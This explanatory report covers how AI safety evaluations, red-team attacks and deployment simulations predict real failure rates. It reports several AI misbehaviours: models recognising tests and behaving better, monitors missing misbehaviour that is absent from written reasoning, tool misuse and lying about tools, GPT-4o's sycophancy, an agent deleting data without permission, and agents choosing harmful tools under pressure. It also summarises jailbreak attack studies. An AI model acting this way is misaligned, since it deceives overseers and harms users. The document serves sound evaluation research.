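For a red-team result to be evidence about the natural failure rate, "safe" and "unsafe" have to mean models with low and high natural failure rates. The evaluator then needs reference models with known natural rates, and must test whether the attack succeeds more often on those that fail more in ordinary use. For example, an attack that extracts phishing websites provides no evidence about calculator hacking if it works equally well on models with high and low rates of calculator hacking.

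### Trials that are not independent

The 150-fold shift assumes that the 100 attacks are independent. If the red team instead used ten templates with ten variations each, and all the variations of a template succeed or fail together, then it ran only ten independent tests, and the shift shrinks to a factor of about 1.7.

Real correlations are usually weaker. Kaur's quick adjustment divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 100 attacks count as about 53 independent attacks, and the shift is about 14-fold. Kaur describes this as an approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary between groups. That model gives a shift of about 33-fold, so the quick adjustment overcorrects in this example, but both methods remove most of the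 apparent evidence.

When an expert adapts each message to the model's earlier replies, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains 100 messages. An independent repetition would have to start again with a different person or random seed. Counting each message separately would greatly exaggerate the evidence for safety.

Published results often don't include enough information to make these adjustments. In Anthropic's report on Claude 2, 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The model gave five responses to each prompt, but the report doesn't state how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. Broadwater's 9,000 answers per model came from only 90 prompts, so they provide far less evidence about how a model would respond to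 new prompts than 9,000 independent tests would.

A single cause can also affect every trial. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model recognises the test and behaves well throughout. An unsafe model then has at least a 10% chance of producing a clean result, however many tests are run, so a clean result can shift the odds towards safety by at most a factor of ten. Kaur similarly argues that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it suspects a test, that strategy limits how much we can learn from all the results together.

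Safety engineers have studied this problem in conventional software. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, analysed failure-free tests of a nuclear power plant's protection system and found that assuming independence can make reliability estimates extremely optimistic. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), found that the effect of this assumption ranges from almost none to far too large to ignore. It also found that a record with no failures can sometimes justify less confidence than one with some failures, perhaps because a perfect record can suggest that the tests were all alike.

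Correlated tests weaken Kaur's finding that modest benchmarks can provide good evidence about common failures. They don't undermine the finding that clean results provide little evidence about rare failures, because correlation makes clean results even less informative. Kaur's boundary between these two cases applies to counting failures in independent tests at the natural rate, and Kaur acknowledges that a method needing fewer trials could move it. Importance sampling needs fewer trials when its requirements hold, as they did in the simulated driving tests of Feng and colleagues.

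## Testing adversarial prompts against measured production failure rates

The most direct way to test a forecast of the natural failure rate is to release the model and count its failures. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI for two forecasting methods. One uses prompts on which earlier models failed, so its sample is skewed, much like a red team's. The other uses the new model to replay ordinary conversations.

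### From Challenging Prompts to production rates

OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. The cards include scores on Challenging Prompts, which are real user prompts that earlier models answered badly. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that error rates on these prompts do not represent error rates in average traffic.

No single factor converts GPT-5.4's failure rates on the Challenging Prompts into its production failure rates. The model gave a disallowed answer to 21% of the Challenging Prompts on harassment, but only about 63 of every 100,000 answers in production broke the harassment rules, a rate about 330 times lower. The production rate was about 60 times lower for sexual content and 1,200 times lower for violence. The model passed every Challenging Prompt on extremism and non-violent wrongdoing (help with illegal acts that involve no physical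 violence), but still failed in production on both.

Williams and colleagues therefore fitted a separate line for each category:

log(production rate) = α · log(failure rate on Challenging Prompts) + β

The researchers chose α and β to fit GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for which they knew both rates, and then put in GPT-5.4's score. If α were 1, the two rates would rise in proportion. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, they calculated a rate from K failures in N answers as (K + ½) ÷ (N + 1).

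With only three points per line, chance can easily determine the slope. On sexual content, the three earlier models failed on 5.4%, 6.6% and 3.9% of the Challenging Prompts, while their production rates were 69, 53 and 89 per 100,000. The model with the worst test score had the lowest production rate, so the fitted α is about −1. GPT-5.4 failed on 6.7% of the prompts, which gives an estimate of 54 per 100,000, about half the observed 110. The line for violent wrongdoing also slopes the wrong way. On extremism, none of the three earlier models failed on any Challenging Prompt, so the scores could not explain why their production rates differed.

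### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation doesn't need a fitted line. To forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates, the researchers took these steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from real conversations with GPT-5.2, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next answer.
3. Run an automated audit of the answers to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a language model grade each answer for every known kind, and use the share of failures as the forecast.
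5. After release, apply the same grader to real GPT-5.4 conversations.

This is naive sampling that uses the previous model's traffic to approximate the new model's input distribution. It replays only one answer per conversation, so it can miss failures that develop as a user responds to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

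The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It covered only the "Thinking" versions of these models, which reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories of failure, 11 of disallowed content and nine of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the results of a tool. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading. Challenging Prompts exist for only nine of the 11 disallowed content categories.

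Before looking at GPT-5.4's production results, the researchers registered three predictions: that simulation would be more accurate than assuming GPT-5.2's rates would continue, that it would also be more accurate than the estimates from Challenging Prompts, and that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of answers.

### Forecasts and results for GPT-5.4

The table shows the nine categories that allow a full comparison. All rates are per 100,000 answers.

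| Category | Estimate from Challenging Prompts | Simulation forecast | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 53.9 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 47.6 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 18.6 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 23.7 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 6.6 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
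| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.7 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |

Simulation was closer than Challenging Prompts in six of the nine categories. The Challenging Prompts estimates had a median error of a factor of about 1.9, but the line used to make them already includes three past production rates for each category. GPT-5.2's production rate alone was closer to the true rate than the Challenging Prompts estimate in five of the nine. It also avoided the two worst Challenging Prompts errors, a factor of 16 for non-violent wrongdoing and more than 30 for extremism, the two categories in which GPT-5.4 passed every Challenging Prompt.

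For the formal comparison, the researchers scored each forecast p against the K failures observed in N answers:

score = −[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)] ÷ N

A lower score means the forecast made the observed count less surprising. They then averaged the differences between the two methods' scores over the nine categories. If neither method were better, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. The test therefore recalculates the average for all 512 combinations of signs and counts how many favour simulation at least as strongly as the observed average. There were 24, so p = 24 ÷ 512, or 0.047. Nearly all of simulation's advantage came from sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism.

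Simulation did not predict GPT-5.4's failure rates better than assuming they would stay the same as GPT-5.2's (p = 0.66). It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but the average score slightly favoured the old rates. The scoring rule gives most weight to common failures, so a few categories largely decided the result. Simulation did very well on lying about tools, where it forecast a rise from 65 to 198 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 207. It did badly on fabricated facts, where it forecast a fall from 268 to 127 but the rate rose to 322. These two results almost cancelled out, and a large error on calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

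Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better where rates changed more. Its estimates were closer than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Changes matter most to a developer, but no one knows before release which rates will change, and forecasting no change is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in those 11 categories.

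### Predicting the direction of change

A developer may care more about whether a failure will become more or less common than about its exact rate. The researchers tested how well each method predicted the direction of change in the nine categories across three successive releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In the 13 cases where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and Challenging Prompts 7 times (54%).

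Three of the six mistakes by Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where every model had zero failures and the researchers counted a tie as wrong. Without extremism, simulation would have been right 9 times out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 times out of 10. The ties are still a weakness, because a test that every model passes can't detect a change, and the production rate for extremism rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. When production rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, both methods were close to guessing, with 8 and 9 correct out of 14.

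OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the simulation forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 and describes the worst errors as roughly ten times larger. Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecasts and outcomes correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation probably reflects large differences between categories, since fabricated facts are about 70 times as common as extremism in GPT-5.4's answers. A forecast can rank the categories well and still be several times too high or too low for each one.

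### Changes to the registered forecasts

The p-value of 0.047 should be read with some caution because it comes from the third version of the analysis. Six weeks after registering their first forecasts, the researchers improved the simulation and registered new ones. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but they had not looked at its failure rates. After seeing the results, they found two errors. A coding mistake had made the Challenging Prompts estimates worse than they should have been, and someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The table shows the number of categories in which simulation scored better, and comes from the version of the paper that Williams and colleagues released in June 2026.

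| Version of the analysis | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, before seeing the outcomes | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, with both errors corrected | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Both corrections made the researchers' own method look worse, which is evidence of their honesty. They also state that the final comparison with Challenging Prompts is not confirmatory. The only forecasts made before the release did not significantly beat Challenging Prompts, even before the correction that strengthened the latter. With nine categories, some closely related, the study could detect only a large and consistent advantage.

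### The failed forecast of calculator hacking

For calculator hacking, the misuse of the search tool described earlier, simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers. The observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

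They traced the error by running a further simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replayed its own conversations. The ratio of forecast to outcome then splits into two parts:

forecast ÷ observed rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations ÷ rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations ÷ observed rate)

Both rates in the first bracket come from simulations with GPT-5.4, so that bracket measures the effect of using older conversations. The second compares the simulated rate with the real one for the same model and traffic, so it measures how closely the simulation matches the real product. The two errors can offset each other. If older conversations doubled the estimate and an unrealistic simulation halved it, the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

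The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the simulated answers with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this. A developer can check for the same problem before a release by replaying the current model on its own conversations and comparing the resulting rates with its known production rates.

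Using older conversations caused smaller errors, even though traffic changes over time. For the typical category, failure rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's system prompts during these periods, so the variation did not come only from users. Williams and colleagues used a long window of conversations, but they conclude that sampling only the most recent ones may be better.

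### Looking for new kinds of failure

Challenging Prompts can measure only failures someone has already put into the set. The researchers can also search the simulated answers for unknown failures. Their automated audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. They call this limited evidence because it involves one fairly common behaviour and they ran the search after the release.

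An audit of about 700,000 production conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misalignment. A new kind that occurred in 2.86 of every 100,000 answers would appear about 20 times on average in that sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten such kinds, the chance that any of them would appear fewer than ten times is at most 5%. The conclusion that any new kind is probably rarer than this assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times. The researchers did not test that assumption for behaviours they had no name for.

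### Do models recognise the tests?

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it does with users. Williams and colleagues used three measures to compare how often GPT-5.2's conversations and reasoning showed signs of this awareness in production, in simulation and in several standard evaluations. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and guessed whether it came from a test. Automated monitors searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how people would grade or oversee it, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

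| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test | States that it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real production traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

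The copy of GPT-5.2 identified 98.9% to 100% of the conversations in each standard evaluation as tests. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Simulated conversations were much harder to identify as tests because real users had written them.

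These figures don't explain why Challenging Prompts gave worse forecasts, because the comparison did not include those prompts. Challenging Prompts also come from real users, so models probably have little reason to take them for tests. The worse forecasts are more likely due to how OpenAI selected the prompts, which over-represent situations where older models failed. A newer model can improve in those situations without improving elsewhere.

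### Simulating a model that uses tools

Replaying a chat is much easier than replaying the work of an agent, which may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and websites. The original files may have since been changed or deleted. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast.

To get around this, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent, with GPT-5.4, and replayed the last turn with GPT-5.5. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. The original session let it reproduce unexpected tool failures, which often lead to misbehaviour.

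In a test of realism, a GPT-5.4 judge saw the real and simulated versions of the same turn and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulation had all of it. Guessing would give 50%. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its misalignment rates were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. This is a useful check on the second part of the error, but it covers one company's employees and is weak evidence of how the public uses coding agents.

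### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, the public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They drew 100,000 conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the final answer. The WildChat estimates differed from the later production rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private traffic. They also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

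Outsiders also lack access to the models' full reasoning, which OpenAI's grader uses to detect deception. When the grader ran without it, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In a companion study of five OpenAI models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat about as often as it had in production, although no earlier model could have shown it in the original conversations. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat has little agentic material. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

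Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. Their ranking agreed with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, on 53 of the 55 pairs of models that appeared in both. This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about high-stakes behaviour, or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary failures. Sheahan and Carroll leave both explanations open, and add that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They had no production data from the other companies, so they could not check the estimated rates for those companies' models.

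### How much the production rates can show

OpenAI staff did all of this validation with OpenAI's data and graders. The traffic came only from ChatGPT users who let the company use their data to improve models. It excluded employees, Codex, conversations with attached files, and the business and temporary chats mentioned earlier. Failure rates could be quite different for a company that builds its own product on the same model. Williams and colleagues encourage other laboratories to run the same comparison on their own traffic.

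Using one grader before and after release makes the forecasts easier to compare, but it can hide the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly flags the same kinds of harmless answer in both samples, the forecast can match the production rate even though both are too high. GPT-5.4's observed rate for self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000, so false alarms can't have been more common than that, but they could make up most of the flagged answers.

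The GPT-5.5 card contains two examples of this problem. The model's score on Challenging Prompts about hate fell from 94% to 87%, but OpenAI found that the grader had penalised the model for translating hateful text, which OpenAI's policy allows. In the replayed conversations, an apparent increase in fabricated facts may have come from the software that removes personal details, because removing them could make a correct answer look invented.

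### Use in later system cards

OpenAI now reports both kinds of measurement. GPT-5.5 failed on 17.8% of the Challenging Prompts about harassment, while the replayed conversations predicted failures in 0.056% of answers, a rate about 320 times lower. In the card, OpenAI describes the replay method as experimental and sometimes significantly biased, and notes that these figures leave out other safeguards, such as filters, so users should see fewer failures. OpenAI says it still based launch decisions on Challenging Prompts in June 2026.

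By September, OpenAI was using simulation to compare agents. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, replayed the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 34 of Astra's answers (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but two other findings make it harder to interpret.

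Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. The close match between simulated and real chats therefore did not carry over to this test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags on tasks where neither model showed this awareness, but a model can recognise a test without writing it down. The monitor also relied on the models' written reasoning, where Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour, according to the same card. Astra may have had fewer flags partly because the monitor missed more of its misbehaviour.

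### Oversampling risky conversations

Simulation at this scale can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. A disaster that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

Williams and colleagues propose replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to cause a failure and reweighting the results, as in importance sampling. Suppose that one in 10 million conversations causes a failure, and that a classifier marks 1% of past conversations as risky, including 90% of those that cause failures. A million replays of risky conversations would then produce about nine failures on average, instead of 0.1 from a uniform sample. Each of the nine would count as one-hundredth of a failure, giving an estimate of 9 in 100 million. The evaluator would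 need a store of 100 million conversations to find a million risky ones, and would still have to sample the rest to look for the other 10% of failures.

The researchers have not tested this proposal. They warn that it would not be enough if a new model gained abilities or tools that caused failures that old conversations could not trigger.

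## When attack results overstate or understate natural failure

OpenAI's forecasts from Challenging Prompts were too high for some kinds of failure and too low for others. Results from deliberate attacks can also overstate or understate how often models fail in ordinary use, and the test conditions often indicate which. In one setting, a theorem relates how easily an attacker can cause an error to how often random inputs cause one.

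### Image classifiers under random noise

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that an image classifier, a model that labels pictures, gets it wrong. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared the distance to the nearest such error with the share of pictures with added Gaussian noise that the classifier mislabels. Gaussian noise adds an independent, normally distributed random amount to every colour value, and the noise level σ is the standard deviation of these amounts.

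Take many noisy copies of one image. Let μ be the share that the classifier mislabels, and let d be the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a result from 1975, states that for μ below one half

d ≤ −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Rearranging it gives a ceiling on the error rate:

μ ≤ Φ(−d ÷ σ)

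If σ is 0.1 and half of the noisy copies lie at least 0.3 from any error, the classifier mislabels at most 0.13% of the copies. If the distance is 0.5, it mislabels at most one in 3.5 million, a rate far too low to confirm by counting errors in a few thousand samples. This bound holds for every classifier, and it is exact when the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary.

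Errors can be very close to an image even when random noise rarely causes them. If the boundary is flat, a 1% error rate under noise with σ = 0.1 means the nearest error is only 0.23 from the original image. On CIFAR-10, whose small images have 3,072 colour values each, noise at this level moves a typical image by about 5.5, more than 20 times as far. An attacker can move straight towards the boundary, whereas random noise mostly moves the image in other directions.

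Ford and colleagues tested five classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, used a gradient-based attack to look for the error nearest to each copy, and took the median distance. These medians were close to the theoretical limit. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial examples moved its errors further away, mainly by making errors in noise less common. But the same kind of training made one classifier of handwritten digits resist small attacks without improving its accuracy in noise.

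The theorem requires the true distance to the nearest error, but an attack finds only the nearest error it can reach. If an attack finds a median distance of 0.5 when the true median is 0.2, the calculated ceiling on the error rate is one in 3.5 million when it should be 2.3%. On a photograph of a panda, an attack restricted to the label "miniature poodle" found an error at a distance of 0.189, while one that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024. Several published defences had only hidden the gradients that attacks follow, so the attacks failed even though errors were still nearby. Counting errors in Gaussian noise would have exposed these defences, because they didn't reduce those errors at all.

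A short distance between an image and the nearest error doesn't prove that errors are common either. Errors scattered in many tiny pockets could lie close to every image and still be almost impossible to hit by chance.

Gaussian noise also differs from the changes ordinary photographs undergo. One ImageNet classifier was 57% accurate on very noisy images but only 10% accurate on the same images saved as compressed JPEGs, although people can barely see the difference. Training on adversarial examples made a CIFAR-10 classifier more resistant to attacks but reduced its accuracy on images with severely altered contrast from 85% to 55%, a drop that a developer who tested only resistance to attacks would have missed.

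Text has no equivalent of Gaussian noise. A slightly noisy picture of a dog still shows a dog, but replacing one medicine's name with another can change the correct answer, and replacing words at random mostly produces nonsense. Similar inequalities hold for strings of independent symbols, like the artificial inputs that Wu and Hilton used, but the words in a real message depend on each other. The theorem would apply if an evaluator added Gaussian noise to a model's numerical representation of a message, as Biroli did, but no chatbot user can send such an input. Nobody has a formula for how users vary their wording, and a change in wording can change the chance of a harmful answer 200,000-fold.

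### Inputs that ordinary users don't send

An attack searches for the worst input, so its results overstate natural failure when ordinary use rarely or never produces such inputs. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) measured this effect on an artificial image task. The classifier's ordinary errors were mostly on difficult images near the true boundary between categories, but attacks found errors almost everywhere, including many obvious mistakes. Limiting the attacks to the kind of images the task produces reduced adversarial errors by 90%. The remaining 10% still came from a search for the worst case, so they don't measure the natural error rate.

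For chatbots, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports a large attack test of three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. An uncensored open model wrote attacks based on 7,826 harmful requests. One model flagged apparent successes, and Franco counted those that at least four of five other models confirmed.

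| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, which revises prompts for up to three rounds and keeps the promising ones | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion, which rewords the request once | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role play | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

Franco confirmed 1,315 harmful answers from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. These totals include results from a fourth method that covered only some of the requests. Franco concludes that, with millions of interactions a day, success rates of this size mean "a steady, reproducible stream of harmful outputs reachable by anyone willing to iterate".

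The experiment supports the claim about people who are willing to iterate. The attacks ran automatically, without a human expert, and most successful searches needed only one or two steps. Someone who makes hundreds of attempts should therefore expect some harmful answers, at least from a model without extra safeguards. Franco notes that the tests left out the system prompts, output filters and monitoring used in real products, which would reduce the success rate. However, the count excludes any harmful answers that the first model failed to flag.

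The number of harmful answers in a deployment also depends on how many people attack it, which the experiment didn't measure. Suppose a service receives 10 million messages a day, and one in 100,000 starts an attack of this kind. At Opus 4.8's combined success rate for tree search and persuasion, 5.76%, those 100 attacks would produce about six harmful answers a day. If one message in 1,000 starts an attack, the total rises to 576. Applying the rate to all 10 million messages would give 576,000, but that counts every message as an attack. None of these figures includes failures in ordinary use.

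The combined rates also reflect Franco's list of requests, whose 55 subcategories contain between 28 and 599 requests each. Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware, where attacks succeeded 26.7% of the time, while both Fable models were at or near zero. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%. A different mix of requests could change which model looks safest. The rates also depend on how often each model refuses. Opus 4.8 answered 91% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, and Fable 5 answered 56%. Among the tree-search attempts they answered, attacks succeeded at almost the same rate, 10.1% and 9.7%.

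The persuasion results are probably the most relevant to ordinary use, because a novelist or a fraud investigator might word a request in much the same way. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the success rate of persuasion rose 18-fold, while that of tree search less than doubled. Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, so the exact increase is uncertain, but it is still a good reason to check how Fable 5.1 answers real professional questions on these subjects.

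### Failures that no one was testing for

Attack results understate natural failure when the attackers are looking for other kinds of failure, because a model can resist every attack and still fail in ordinary use. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, and that none of the pre-release tests tracked sycophancy.

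OpenAI had also run an A/B test, comparing two versions of the model among a small number of real users. The inputs came from ordinary use, but the test still didn't reveal the problem. OpenAI judged the results by measures such as thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences and how much they used the model, and people often like agreeable answers. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, so the test relied partly on a signal that had probably encouraged the sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it. OpenAI gave no figures for how often the model was sycophantic, so outsiders can't calculate how far the tests understated the problem.

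A similar gap appeared with an OpenAI model designed to work on its own for very long periods. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its pre-release evaluations had missed unwanted behaviour that staff saw during limited internal use. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations based on this behaviour, and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access. Calculator hacking also reached users before anyone had a test for it.

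A model can do well on jailbreak tests but badly on other safety tests. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model gave unsafe answers to between 3% and 7% of jailbreak prompts, depending on the subject, but in 73% of a set of difficult conversations with users who showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI built this set from cases that its models handled badly, so 73% isn't a natural failure rate, but the jailbreak scores didn't reveal the weakness. An update in October improved the model's score in every jailbreak category, but its rate of made-up answers on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions, rose slightly from 49% to 52%.

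### Long conversations

Benchmarks such as AdvBench consist of single requests, but people in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and may weaken as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer the safeguards should prevent.

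OpenAI didn't say how often this happens. A test of short conversations understates the overall failure rate more when long conversations are more common. Suppose a model fails on one in 10,000 messages early in a conversation and one in 100 after the hundredth message, and 1% of all messages come that late. The overall rate is then about 2 in 10,000, so a short test would understate it by a factor of two and would understate the rate after the hundredth message by a factor of 100.

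Two months later, OpenAI reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further changes to help the model notice risks that develop gradually. Neither announcement gives a failure rate for long conversations in ordinary use.

### Hard mental-health tests and production traffic

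OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports both results on hard test conversations and estimates from real traffic for OpenAI's October 2025 update. OpenAI selected more than 1,000 test conversations in each of three areas because they were likely to cause bad answers. A failure here is an answer that doesn't fully follow OpenAI's guidelines.

| Area | Failures on the hard test, before and after | Reduction on the hard test | Estimated reduction in production | Share of messages with possible signs |
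|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% | 0.01% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% | 0.03% |

The hard tests correctly showed that the update helped in all three areas, but they overstated the improvement in two. For psychosis and mania, failures fell about ninefold on the test and threefold in production. For emotional reliance, they fell about 17-fold on the test and fivefold in production. For self-harm, the two estimates nearly match, although the production figure also includes the effect of other safeguards.

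OpenAI's choice of conversations may explain part of the difference. The tests for mental health and emotional reliance were new and, like Challenging Prompts, over-represented cases that existing models handled badly. OpenAI may also have targeted the training at problems like those in the tests. Clinicians found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than the older GPT-4o in difficult conversations. They agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of the answers, so what counted as a failure was uncertain.

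OpenAI doesn't publish the production failure rates behind these reductions, but a rough calculation shows that they must be far below the test scores. About one message in 10,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the earlier model had failed on 73% of these, it would have produced about 7 such failures per 100,000 messages of all kinds. The real rate was probably lower, because most of these messages were presumably easier than the test conversations. Treating 73% as the failure rate for all messages would therefore overstate the real rate at least 10,000-fold. The one-in-10,000 estimate is also uncertain, since OpenAI says its detection system flags some harmless conversations and misses some unsafe ones.

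### Agents under pressure

An agent can also do harm without anyone deceiving it or asking it to. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a task and two simulated tools that they were told would achieve the same result. One tool was safe. The other was harmful, and the instructions warned the agent not to use it and described the damage it would cause. The safe tool always returned an error that blamed the system behind the tool, not the agent. The researchers then increased the pressure on the agent in one of six ways, such as tighter deadlines, financial pressure or a shortage of resources.

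The benchmark has 5,874 tasks about cyberattacks, biological and chemical hazards, and agents that copy or spread themselves. Its main measure is an aggregate score for an agent's tendency to choose the harmful tool. Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0%. All four models that Sehwag and colleagues compared in detail chose harmful tools much more often under high pressure than under none. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the harmful tools had alarming names and 59.3% when they had harmless-sounding ones, although the tools and warnings were otherwise the same.

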